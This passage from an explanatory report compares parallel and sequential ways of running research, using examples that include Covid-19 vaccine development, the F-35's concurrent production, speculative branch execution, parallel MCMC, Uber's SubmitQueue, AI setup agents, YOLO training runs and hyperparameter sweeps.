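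Scherer's player throws darts at random and keeps every payoff they hit, but hitting the same payoff twice earns nothing extra. This is not quite best-of-N, which keeps only the best result. At $4,000 a throw or less, it paid to throw at least 100 darts. At $6,000, the best number was 50. At $8,000, which is more than the average payoff, 20 throws still earned a net $80,650. The results depended heavily on luck even with 40 boards, and Scherer is confident only that the best number lies somewhere between 15 and 40 when throws cost about this much.

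The attempts also have to be independent. Scherer warns that an organisation that favours certain technical approaches will hit the same targets repeatedly. If quality is normally distributed and half its variance comes from something all the attempts share, such as a mistaken assumption, the best of 100 is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average, no better than the best of 16 independent attempts. Poor measurement also reduces the benefit, because the attempt with the highest score may not be the best one.

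When people compete to solve a problem, adding attempts can also change how hard they try. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 software contests in a 2011 paper and found that participants tried less hard when they had more rivals, although the chance that somebody would find an exceptional solution rose. Extra competitors made the results worse for fairly predictable problems, where the loss of effort mattered more, but improved them for very uncertain ones. A company that assigns its own staff or machines to the attempts may not have this problem, but the finding about uncertainty agrees with Nelson's.

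Some older evidence also suggests that considering many alternatives isn't always a good sign. Allen (1965), in *Solving Strategies in Parallel Research and Development*, followed three sets of parallel projects and recorded each week how likely the engineers thought they were to adopt each approach. The groups with the better-rated solutions considered fewer approaches and tended to compare them two at a time. The sample is small, and perhaps the better engineers didn't bother with bad ideas. Allen also found that the longer an approach had been the favourite, the harder it was to reject, which is a risk for any team that commits to one approach early.

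### When to test one at a time

Small batches make more sense when tests are expensive or delay costs little. In Loch and colleagues' model with 100 equally likely candidates, the team should test one at a time if a test costs more than about 50 rounds of delay, and all at once if a round of delay costs at least as much as 100 tests. Scherer notes that small university projects usually work in sequence, which makes sense if nobody loses much by waiting.

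Learning is harder to put into a formula. The square-root rule assumes that, with 100 candidates, a failed test eliminates one and gives no information about the other 99. If every test could rule out half of the remaining candidates, seven tests in a row would be enough to leave one.

Loch and colleagues compare such searches to the children's game in which players call out "warmer" as someone gets closer to a hidden spot. Sequential testing is very efficient when quality rises steadily towards a single best design, because each result shows where to look next. When every design fails except one, a failed test gives no such guidance. They suggest this is why engineers tend to work in sequence on well-understood problems, while the early search for Alzheimer's drugs involves much more parallel testing.

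Learning can make a large difference to best-of-N too. A team with 100 attempts could make them in ten rounds of ten, basing each round on the best attempt from the previous one. Even if the later attempts vary only a quarter as much as the first ten, the final result is on average about five standard deviations above the original average, compared with 2.5 for 100 attempts at once. This assumes that there is always room for improvement, which is optimistic.

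Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, tried to use the choices and results in 21 projects to infer how fast teams learn during a project. A fairly slow rate of learning fitted best. Slow learning makes waiting for results less valuable, which strengthens the case for parallel work, at least in large development projects of that period.

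Learning from earlier tests may also explain why BASF used only 24 reactors. By the square-root rule, 24 is the best number for 20,000 equally likely candidates only if a round of delay costs about a thirty-fifth as much as a test. That seems far too little for such a valuable process. The price of building the reactors, which the rule leaves out, must have been part of the reason. But if Mittasch had had 20,000 reactors in 1909 and had to plan every test in advance, he would presumably have filled many of them with pure metals, which chemists had used as ammonia catalysts until then.

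## Covid-19 vaccines and the F-35: starting the next stage before the last one ends

A project can finish sooner by testing more alternatives at once or by overlapping its stages. General Groves overlapped stages when he told DuPont to begin the plutonium plants before any reactor had worked. This approach had very different results in two American government programmes. In 2020 the government paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked, and the first people outside the trials received them within a year. The Pentagon bought F-35 fighters for more than a decade while testing continued, and it is still paying for problems it found late.

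### Six vaccines on three platforms

The government announced its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May 2020. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, and its director of vaccines, Matthew Hepburn, explained the plan in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). They wanted eight vaccines, two on each of four "platforms". A platform is a general method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus fairly quickly. The programme ended up with six vaccines on three platforms:

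- mRNA (Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech), which gives human cells the genetic instructions for a protein on the virus's surface
- viral vector (Janssen and AstraZeneca), which delivers those instructions inside a harmless version of a cold virus
- protein (Novavax and Sanofi/GSK), which injects the protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), no licensed vaccine had used either of the first two platforms, while the third had a long record. The variety protected the programme against the failure of any one platform, but all six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the same "spike" protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed.

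### Eleven months instead of ten years

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. After animal studies, a developer runs a phase 1 trial on fewer than 100 people to check safety, then a phase 2 trial on up to a few hundred, and finally a much larger phase 3 trial to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. Two companies told GAO that developers follow this order partly to limit financial risk. Each phase is expensive, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next.

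Moderna's vaccine went much faster. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* gives the first two dates in this table.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and government scientists settle the vaccine's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer in phase 1 | 63 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 196 |
| 16 November | First result on efficacy | 308 |
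| 18 December | Emergency authorisation | 340 |

The companies saved time by overlapping the trials. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before it completed phase 1. All six first collected safety and antibody results from a small group, but they spent much less time than usual studying them. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally review phase 2 data for six months before starting phase 3, but that this time they took three weeks. At least half the companies also began phase 1 before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from other vaccines on the same platform.

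The companies also began manufacturing before they had phase 3 results, largely at the government's expense. Gary Disbrow, acting director of the agency that funded much of the work, estimated in BNN Bloomberg's *Covid-19 Vaccine Push Lacks a Key Ingredient* that waiting for those results would have delayed manufacturing by six to eight months.

Together, the shorter review and the early manufacturing probably brought the first large deliveries forward by about a year. This rough estimate comes from one company and one official, but it suggests that overlap explains only part of the gap between eleven months and ten years. Slaoui and Hepburn also credit better vaccine platforms and what scientists had learned from the related virus that caused SARS.

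### Waiting for people to fall ill

The companies couldn't get a phase 3 result just by working faster. Participants received either the vaccine or a placebo and went back to normal life, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught Covid-19. As ANCOR's *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) explains, an independent board compared the infections in the two groups at points fixed in advance. At Moderna's first comparison, 95 participants had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 94% of cases.

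A larger trial shortens this wait. Suppose half of 30,000 participants receive a placebo, and 0.5% of unprotected people fall ill each month. The placebo group will have 75 cases a month, and if the vaccine prevents 95% of cases, the vaccinated group will have about four. The trial will reach 150 cases in just under two months, compared with about 19 months for a trial with 3,000 participants. Operation Warp Speed planned trials of 30,000 to 50,000 people and used forecasts of the epidemic to choose the sites. Even so, Slaoui and Hepburn expected results by early 2021 only if the virus kept spreading, and a vaccine would have been very hard to test in a country that had stopped the epidemic.

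Enrolling more participants shortens the wait for infections, but not the interval between doses or the follow-up for side effects. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and the authorisation relied on a median of two months' follow-up. The trial would have needed about three months even if Moderna had enrolled everyone on the first day and seen hundreds of infections immediately. The actual trial took less than five months from the first injection to authorisation. Some researchers proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but that would have removed only the wait for infections.

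The shorter schedule doesn't seem to have produced misleading results. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* cites a later analysis of 50 studies, in which the two mRNA vaccines were 84% to 86% effective at keeping adults out of hospital, although protection declined over time.

### The doses made in advance

The table shows the health department's early funding figures, as ANCOR reproduces them, and what happened to each vaccine in the United States.

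| Vaccine | Federal funding ($ billion) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2.48 | Authorised December 2020 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 1.95 | Authorised December 2020 |
| Janssen | 1.46 | Authorised February 2021, restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| Novavax | 1.67 | Authorised July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | 1.20 | Never authorised, though widely used abroad |
| Sanofi/GSK | 2.10 | Never authorised |

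About 59% of this money went to the four vaccines that came later or not at all. That share overstates the waste, since Janssen's vaccine was useful in 2021 and other countries used AstraZeneca's. Pfizer's contract, unlike the others, covered only doses, not development work.

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to the vaccines, according to GAO. *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021) puts the programme's contracts at more than $31 billion, including treatments and supplies. Both sums were small compared with the more than $2 trillion of emergency spending that Congress had approved in March 2020. Early manufacturing was well worth the money if it shortened the crisis by even a few weeks.

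Starting production early did not yield as many doses as the programme's leaders had hoped. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, which BioCentury describes as too optimistic by an order of magnitude. The actual figure was just over 20 million, although trucks began delivering both mRNA vaccines within 24 hours of authorisation. Companies no longer had to wait for trial results before starting production, but shortages of supplies, trained staff and plants that could fill vials then held them back. One facility waited four to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week.

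Making several vaccines at once also caused problems. At a Baltimore plant that produced both viral vector vaccines, ingredients from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's in early 2021 and ruined up to 15 million doses.

### When overlap pays

Engineers and management researchers had studied this kind of trade-off long before the pandemic. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, used two properties of the work to determine when overlapping activities makes sense, whereas the common advice was to overlap them as much as possible. "Evolution" is how quickly the earlier stage settles on its final result, and "sensitivity" is how much work the later stage has to redo if that result changes. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a factory mould. If a company makes the mould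 early and the product's design then changes, it has to alter or replace the mould.

Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann (2006), in *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities*, summarise the recommendations for the four possible combinations:

| | Later stage is cheap to redo | Later stage is expensive to redo |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier stage settles quickly** | Use preliminary results and finalise some of them early | Finalise the earlier stage early, then start |
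| **Earlier stage settles slowly** | Use preliminary results and update the later work | Split the work into smaller parts if possible, otherwise overlap little |

A preliminary result can be a rough drawing, an early antibody reading or, in AI, a saved copy of a model that is still training.

A simplified calculation shows why the cost of rework matters so much. Suppose a team starts the later stage $x$ days before the earlier one ends. If nothing changes, the project finishes $x$ days sooner. But there is a probability $p$ that a late change will force the team to spend $r$ extra days on rework, so the average saving is

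$$S = x - p\,r$$

Both $p$ and $r$ tend to rise with $x$, because a team that starts earlier relies on less settled information and has more finished work to redo. If the earlier stage lasts 100 days, the chance of a late change might be $x$ per cent. If each day of work already done takes $k$ days to redo or repair, then

$$S = x - \frac{k\,x^2}{100}$$

The average saving is largest when $x = 50/k$. A team that can throw the work away and start again has $k = 1$, so it should start 50 days early, which saves 25 days on average. It never finishes later than if it had waited, although it does pay for any discarded work. If repairs take twice as long as the original work ($k = 2$), the team should start only 25 days early, which saves 12.5 days on average. Starting 50 days early would then save nothing on average, and starting any earlier would, on average, finish the project later than waiting.

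Vaccine manufacturing could overlap with testing because the design was unlikely to change and a failure would require no repairs. Moderna settled its vaccine's sequence before the first trial, and phase 3 was meant to test the vaccine rather than redesign it. If the vaccine failed, the doses would be discarded. The companies also reduced the risk of late changes in ways that Bogus and colleagues recommend for roads and buildings. One is to use standard components, as the vaccine makers did with existing platforms. Another is "overdesign", such as planning a larger drainage pipe than may be needed so that work can continue before the exact requirement is known. Similarly, one vaccine company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose a tolerable one with the best chance of working and accepted that it might be higher than necessary.

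Sanofi and GSK had to make the kind of late change that is a risk in the model. In December 2020 they announced that their vaccine produced too weak a response in older adults because the doses contained too little of the protein. Adjusting the formula and running another phase 2 trial delayed them by months.

### Buying the F-35 before it was finished

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the American armed forces and their allies. The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470 of them, and GAO reports that upgrading, maintaining and operating them over the programme's life will cost more than $2 trillion.

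The first F-35 flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon ordered production aircraft the following year. Development flight tests lasted until 2018. The Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, by which time Lockheed Martin had built nearly 1,000 aircraft. Defence officials call this overlap between testing and production "concurrency". They wanted to replace ageing fighters quickly, and they expected computer simulations to reveal most of the design's flaws before the flight tests did.

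The simulations missed some important flaws. In late 2010 a main bulkhead of the Marine Corps version cracked in a ground test after about 1,500 of a planned 16,000 simulated flight hours. Engineers had to strengthen the part in new aircraft and modify those Lockheed Martin had already built. Durability tests take a long time by design, so serious flaws can appear years after production begins.

In 2013 Congress's auditors reported that the Pentagon planned to buy 289 F-35s for $57.8 billion before development flight tests ended. Reworking aircraft from the first ten annual orders was expected to cost about $1.7 billion, or roughly 3% of that price. That figure doesn't account for aircraft being unable to perform their missions while they wait for repairs. But overlapping production with testing let the Marine Corps declare its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, almost three years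 before the development flight tests finished, though with limited software.

The same problem has returned with the F-35's upgrades. The main package, Block 4, adds weapons, better radar and electronic warfare equipment, and depends on new computers and software called Technology Refresh 3. Lockheed Martin began building aircraft with the new computers before the software was ready, and the Pentagon refused to accept them for a year from July 2023. It then accepted them with unfinished software, for training only. In 2024, all 110 aircraft arrived late, by an average of 238 days, according to GAO figures in Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025). AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* reports that Technology Refresh 3 has slipped by three years to 2026, and that Block 4 is more than $6 billion over budget and at least five years late.

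GAO's latest audit, *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026), covers aircraft already in service. The share of time in which an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, and the share in which it could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Overlap is only one of the causes. Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on new aircraft with delayed software, but also on corrosion and a shortage of parts, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

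In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, the F-35's design settled slowly and its production was expensive to redo, which is the worst combination for overlapping design and production. An aircraft is also hard to change one part at a time, because a stronger bulkhead adds weight and a new computer needs more cooling. The fighters cost around $100 million each, so the Pentagon could hardly scrap them and had to repair them or use them as they were.

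Based on the model, reducing the overlap or settling the design sooner should help, and some current proposals would do that. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Block 4 will now include fewer capabilities. GAO wants the programme to make more use of digital models that developers can test in simulation, although the F-35's history is a reason not to expect too much from them. AVweb reports that GAO has also recommended smaller orders, which would leave fewer aircraft to repair if testing reveals another flaw but make the armed forces wait longer for the rest.

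## Running every branch before the result is known: why the cost grows exponentially

When a result determines which experiment comes next, a team that doesn't want to wait can guess the result or prepare for every possible one, as in the earlier example, which used seven runs instead of three. Chip designers, statisticians and software companies have all faced this choice, and their measurements show how many resources each approach uses.

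### The price of one more step

Suppose each experiment has $b$ possible results that call for different next experiments. To run $k$ steps at once, a team needs one version of the first experiment, $b$ versions of the second, $b^2$ of the third, and so on. The number of runs is

$$R = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{k-1} = \frac{b^k - 1}{b - 1}$$

and only $k$ of them turn out to matter. With $b = 2$, each result might be "keep the change" or "drop it". With $b = 4$, it might be the best of four learning rates.

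| Steps run at once | Runs with two results per step | Runs with four results per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 15 | 85 |
| 5 | 31 | 341 |
| 6 | 63 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 349,525 |

Solving the formula for $k$ gives the number of steps that a given number of machines can cover:

$$k = \log_b\big(1 + (b-1)R\big)$$

The number of steps that can be covered in advance grows only with the logarithm of the computing power. With two possible results per step, 1,023 machines cover ten steps and about a million cover 20. With four possible results, each extra step takes roughly four times as many machines.

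A team doesn't have to run the whole chain at once, though. It can cover a few steps in each round and then start again from the result. For a chain of 60 steps with two results each, the options include:

| Steps per round | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 90 |
| 3 | 20 | 140 |
| 4 | 15 | 225 |
| 6 | 10 | 630 |
| 10 | 6 | 6,138 |

When each step has two possible results, halving the time takes only 50% more runs, which many teams would gladly accept, but finishing ten times faster takes 102 times as many. With four possible results per step, even halving the time takes 2.5 times as many runs, and finishing three times faster takes seven times as many.

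### Following the likeliest path

A cheaper approach is to guess each result and run only the experiments that follow from the guesses. The first experiment is always useful. The second is useful if the first guess is right, the third if the first two guesses are right, and so on. If each guess is right with probability $p$, the expected number of useful steps from $k$ runs is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1} = \frac{1 - p^k}{1 - p}$$

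At $p = 0.8$, five runs give 3.4 useful steps on average. Adding more runs never raises the average above $1/(1-p)$, which is five here.

| Chance that a guess is right | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 20 |

Better guessing raises the limit quickly. Improving accuracy from 85% to 90% makes the average distance between wrong guesses 50% longer (Uht, Sindagi and Somanathan, 1997, *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques*).

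### Giving each machine to the likeliest branch

Both methods use extra machines inefficiently. Running every branch assigns most of them to unlikely combinations of results, while following one path assigns them to experiments that depend on so many earlier guesses that at least one is probably wrong.

The computer engineer Augustus Uht proposed a mixture in 1992, which he called disjoint eager execution. Each machine goes to the branch that the project is most likely to reach, among those that don't yet have one. The chance of reaching a branch is the product of the chances of the results that lead to it. At first the machines go to the predicted path. Once the project is less likely to reach the next branch on that path than an alternative branch that follows from an early wrong guess, the next machine goes to the alternative.

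*Disjoint Eager Execution* (Uht, 2002) illustrates this with six speculative paths and predictions that are right 70% of the time. If all six paths follow the predictions, the last has a 12% chance of being useful. If they cover both sides of each branch, the last has a 9% chance. Under the mixture, every path has at least a 21% chance. The average number of useful paths is 2.06 for following the predictions, 2.00 for covering both sides and 2.28 for the mixture.

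The difference is small with six paths but grows with the number of machines. This table counts the expected useful steps per round with two results per step and guesses that are right 80% of the time:

| Machines | Every branch | Likeliest path | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 31 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 127 | 7 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 5.0 | 13.6 |

Even the mixture doesn't escape the logarithm. With $M$ machines, a round can end at $M + 1$ different points in the tree of possible results, so its outcome carries at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits of information. Each step accounts for $H$ bits on average, where

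$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The expected number of useful steps therefore can't exceed $\log_2(M+1)/H$, no matter how the team assigns its machines. Doubling the number of machines adds about one step when guesses are no better than a coin toss, 1.4 steps when they are right 80% of the time, and 3.5 steps when they are right 95% of the time.

This formula shows that speculation works best when $H$ is small, which means the team already has a good idea of what each experiment will show. But $H$ also measures how much the team learns, on average, from a result, so speculation helps least with the experiments that teach the most.

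### Branches in a computer program

A program is a list of instructions, and a processor can carry out several at the same time if none depends on the others. But every few instructions the program reaches a conditional branch, such as "if the balance is below zero, charge a fee". The processor can't determine which instructions come next until it has checked the balance.

Riseman and Foster (1972), in *The Inhibition of Potential Parallelism by Conditional Jumps*, studied how much these branches slow a processor. They considered how seven programs written for an ordinary computer of the time would run on a machine with unlimited memory and processing units that carries out each instruction as early as possible. Citing this and later work, *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* reports that a processor that waits at every branch can run only about 1.6 times as fast as one that takes the instructions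 in order, and that removing the effects of branches completely could make it 25 to 158 times as fast.

Riseman and Foster also proposed following both sides of each branch until the correct one is known. According to Uht, even a small fraction of the possible gain required a prohibitive amount of resources.

Uht and Sindagi (1995), in *Disjoint eager execution*, reported that the mixture produced more parallelism than either branch prediction or following both sides, given the same hardware. The 1997 survey that they wrote with Somanathan includes these results for general-purpose programs:

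| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Wait at every branch | 1.6 |
| Follow one predicted path | 3.6 |
| Follow both sides of each branch | 7.6 |
| Mixture | 8.5 |
| Mixture, ignoring false dependencies | 31.9 |
| Perfect foresight | 53.8 |

The figures come from several simulations with different assumptions, so the smaller differences don't mean much, but the jump from 8.5 to 31.9 is too large to dismiss. Processors usually treat every instruction after a branch as dependent on it, even though many of those instructions will run whichever way the branch goes. If the program in the example above prints the date after dealing with the fee, it can do so without knowing the balance. Once the simulated processor stopped making such instructions wait, it ran almost four times as fast.

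Research teams can do something similar before starting speculative runs, by checking which experiments really depend on the last result. Maximal update parametrization, described earlier, removes a step from the tuning chain in this way.

The simulations also show that a good predictor needs few side branches. One design in the survey, for a predictor with 90% accuracy, puts 24 of its 34 paths on the main prediction and the other ten on alternatives.

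Uht and his colleagues hoped to fit a processor based on these ideas on a single chip by about 2000, with a speed-up of 20 or more. Their survey listed no commercial chip that used the mixture. The processors then on sale mostly followed one predicted path, which needs much simpler hardware.

### Random walks in statistics

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, is a statistical method for finding which values of a model's unknown quantities fit the data. The computer starts with one set of values, proposes a small random change and calculates how well the new values fit. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that depends partly on chance. The next proposal starts from the resulting values, so a single chain of steps is sequential. With a lot of data, each calculation can be slow.

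MCMC fits the branching formula unusually well because every step has two possible results. The computer can draw all its random numbers in advance and list the proposals on every branch with almost no computation. Only comparing the proposals with the data takes much computation. Brockwell (2005), in *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation by Pre-Fetching*, suggested making these comparisons for future steps in parallel. According to *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016), if $J$ processors cover every branch, the chain runs $\log_2 J$ times as fast, ignoring the time for communication and bookkeeping.

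Other researchers tried following only the most likely path. A well-tuned chain typically accepts about 23% of proposals, so the best simple guess is that it will reject the next one. Angelino, Kohler and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching* that guessing this way can make the chain at most about 4.3 times as fast. This is the $1/(1-p)$ limit, where $p = 0.77$ is the probability that a guess is right. The speedup reaches about four with 16 processors, and adding more gains almost nothing.

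A statistician could make the guesses more accurate by proposing large changes that the computer nearly always rejects. Angelino and colleagues note that this gives good speed-ups but makes the chain explore less effectively, because it barely moves despite taking many steps.

Their own method is a mixture with better predictions. Processors first check a proposal against part of the data to estimate roughly whether it will be accepted. They then concentrate on the branches the chain will probably reach, and abandon a branch once it looks unlikely. The full data still determine every step the chain actually takes, so a wrong prediction wastes time without changing the answer.

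Early on, while the chain was still moving towards plausible values, the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of processors, up to 64. Later it fell back to the logarithm of that number. This is probably because many decisions are easy when the chain is far from the answer, whereas near the answer most proposals fit about equally well and a rough comparison can't separate them. The same may be true of research, where early results are often obvious and later improvements small.

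*PreSTO* (2026) applies predictive prefetching to a method of sampling text from language models. It also describes how to combine prefetching with methods that test several candidates from the current position at once. In this report's terms, that combines speculative runs with wider rounds.

### Uber's queue of code changes

Uber keeps much of its software in a few very large shared code repositories. Each change has to work with all the changes accepted before it. The safest method is to test them one after another, but with a thousand changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change would wait more than 20 days.

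*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes SubmitQueue, the system Uber built to shorten this wait. Because each pending change can pass or fail, testing every combination of $n$ changes in advance would take $2^n - 1$ builds, only $n$ of which would be needed. Each build compiles the code and runs its tests. SubmitQueue estimates how likely each build is to be needed and runs the likeliest ones first. Its predictions come from a statistical model that was trained on Uber's past changes and is 97% accurate.

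The engineers compared it with other methods by replaying real changes to Uber's iPhone software at a rate of 500 an hour. This table shows the median wait as a multiple of the wait in a system with perfect foresight:

| Method | 100 machines | 500 machines |
|---|---|---|
| SubmitQueue | 2.56 | 1.26 |
| Test every combination | 11.21 | 9.04 |
| Assume that every change will pass | 8.54 | 8.77 |

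The formulas predict almost exactly this pattern. Five times as many machines shortened the wait by only a fifth when the system tested every combination, and didn't help at all when it followed a single path. Only SubmitQueue made good use of them. Testing conflicting changes one at a time was far worse than any of these methods, with a median wait about 80 times as long as with perfect foresight.

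The comparison comes from Uber, which built the system, and the conditions favored speculation because Uber had thousands of similar past changes to learn from. A research team choosing among new ideas would be unlikely to predict results with close to 97% accuracy.

SubmitQueue also looks for changes that can't affect each other. If the second and third of three changes are independent, covering every case takes five builds instead of seven. Checking for independence shortened the longest waits for every method in the comparison, including the one with perfect predictions.

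Estimating probabilities didn't remove the waste. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SubmitQueue was stopping 40% to 65% of its builds before they finished, because newly submitted changes made other builds look more useful. Uber then set a minimum probability for starting a build and added predictions of how long each build would take. With these changes, Uber ran fewer speculative builds, resource use fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37%.

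Uber does want every branch in one situation, when a small change is waiting behind a large one that takes hours to test. If the small change passes both with the large one and without it, its result doesn't depend on the large change, so the system can accept it immediately. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* credits this rule with a 74% improvement in waiting time. Similarly, if a research team finds that the same learning rate is best for both of the network widths it is considering, it can settle on that rate before it knows which width is better.

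### AI agents that race different routes

SpecBuild, the system in *Speculative Forking* that sets up software projects, is a more recent test with AI agents. It had 334 setup tasks, drawn from 40 projects in nine programming languages, and in each one it had to get the project's tests to run correctly. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results were:

| Method | Success | Minutes per task | Cost per task (US cents) |
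|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working in sequence | 22.2% | 57.4 | 1.4 |
| The same agent with a larger budget | 25.1% | 81.3 | 5.0 |
| Best-of-N with five independent agents | 24.8% | 52.6 | 5.8 |
| Several planned routes at once | 29.9% | 32.7 | 4.5 |
| Planned routes and prepared repairs (SpecBuild) | 30.8% | 28.0 | 4.8 |

SpecBuild halved the time and raised the success rate, but cost more than three times as much as the single agent. Most of the improvement came from trying different approaches at once. Before starting, the system plans a main approach and a few alternatives that would still work if particular assumptions behind the main one were wrong. The five independent agents had no such plan and presumably often repeated one another's mistakes. Scherer's warning about research organisations that keep hitting the same targets seems to apply to AI agents too.

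SpecBuild's prepared repairs are closer to speculation on a single result. In one project, an agent working in sequence took 19.3 minutes to discover that a programming tool was missing, and another 9.1 minutes to try again with the tool installed. SpecBuild predicted the failure and started an alternative while the first attempt was still running, and it finished in 11.4 minutes. Because it prepares for only one failure ahead, it avoids the exponential growth of a deep tree.

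The success rate rose from 22.2% with one route to 30.8% with three. Adding more routes raised it only slightly further. When SpecBuild set the number of routes automatically, it used an average of 2.87.

The comparison with best-of-N is a little unfair, because the system took the first environment that any of the five agents submitted. Keeping the best one might well have worked more often. SpecBuild had the same weakness. It submitted an environment for 46.7% of the tasks, and about a third of those submissions were wrong. Its lead over best-of-N is also only 20 tasks out of 334.

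### Several untested changes in one large run

AI researchers sometimes follow a guessed path in a more extreme way. Suppose a team has five ideas for improving a language model: a new training algorithm, a different data mix and three changes to the network's design. The careful method is to test them one at a time, keeping each that helps before adding the next. Instead, the team can put all five into one large training run without testing them separately. Researchers call this a **YOLO run**, after "you only live once".

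An ordinary guessed path would use five runs at the same time, the first with one change, the second with two, and so on up to all five. If the third change is harmful, the first three runs show this, and the team keeps what it learned about the first two changes. A YOLO run trains only the version with all five changes. This uses much less compute, but the team gets only one result.

If each of the five changes works independently with probability $q$, all five work with probability $q^5$. The table shows how quickly this falls as $q$ decreases. The third column assumes that a team whose YOLO run fails then tests the five changes one at a time, which takes five more rounds.

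| Chance that each change works | Chance that all five work | Average rounds | Chance that at most one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 2.1 | 98% |
| 90% | 59% | 3.0 | 92% |
| 80% | 33% | 4.4 | 74% |
| 70% | 17% | 5.2 | 53% |

The careful method always takes five rounds, so the gamble saves time on average if each change has more than a 72% chance of working. Experienced researchers may well reach that rate with ideas that have already worked elsewhere. With more speculative ideas, the team would finish sooner by testing them in order.

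When a YOLO run fails, the team loses the computing time and learns little. Five changes can each be included or left out, which gives 32 combinations, and the failure rules out only one. If a single change was bad, the team may discard the four good ones with it. Even a successful run can mislead, since large gains from some changes can hide a loss from another.

Software companies have the same problem when they test changes in batches. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe a system used for Google's Chromium browser that runs about four hours of tests on each batch and rejects the whole batch if any test fails. Engineers then have to find the faulty change, while the good ones wait for another round.

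Separate tests aren't a complete safeguard, either. Before one launch of Uber's app for riders, engineers added hundreds of changes that had each passed their own tests but together made the app perform much worse. The engineers spent several hours narrowing down the cause by repeatedly dividing the code's history. Finding one bad change among eight this way takes three more rounds of testing, which is a nuisance with software tests but a serious delay when each round is a training run that lasts weeks.

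A team can guard against a harmful change by starting five more runs alongside the YOLO run, each leaving out a different change. If exactly one change is harmful, the run without it should stand out. The last column of the table shows how often the team would have its answer after one round. At 90% per change, six runs would be enough 92% of the time, compared with 59% for the YOLO run alone. But the YOLO run already takes a noticeable share of the laboratory's computing power, and few teams have enough for six copies, so they usually have to choose between testing the changes on smaller models first and risking the YOLO run alone.

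## Hyperparameter sweeps: many settings in few rounds

When a full-size experiment is too expensive to repeat, researchers usually test on smaller models, and they rely on this heavily for tuning hyperparameters. Tuning is probably the easiest part of AI research to run in parallel. A team can train one network with a learning rate of 0.001 and another with 0.003 at the same time, because neither run depends on the other. It can also list the candidates in advance, since a learning rate is only a number. An early result gives at most a hint about which settings to try next, and a team with enough machines can often do without the hint by testing more settings at once.

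### Grids and random search

The simplest method is grid search. The team picks a few values of each hyperparameter and trains a network with every combination. Five values for each of two hyperparameters take 25 runs, which a laboratory (or an AI agent with enough machines) can start at the same time. With six hyperparameters, the number of runs rises to 15,625.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued for choosing the combinations at random instead of from a grid. Usually only a few hyperparameters have much effect, but which ones matter varies between data sets, so a team can't safely leave the rest out. Suppose a team is tuning two hyperparameters and only the learning rate matters. A five-by-five grid tests only five learning rates, five times each, while 25 random combinations test 25. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with an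 earlier study that had used grids and manual tuning. Over the same ranges, random search found networks as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time that a pure grid needed.

Random search needs only one round, and the number of runs is easy to estimate. If a fraction $q$ of all combinations is good enough, the chance that $n$ random runs include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

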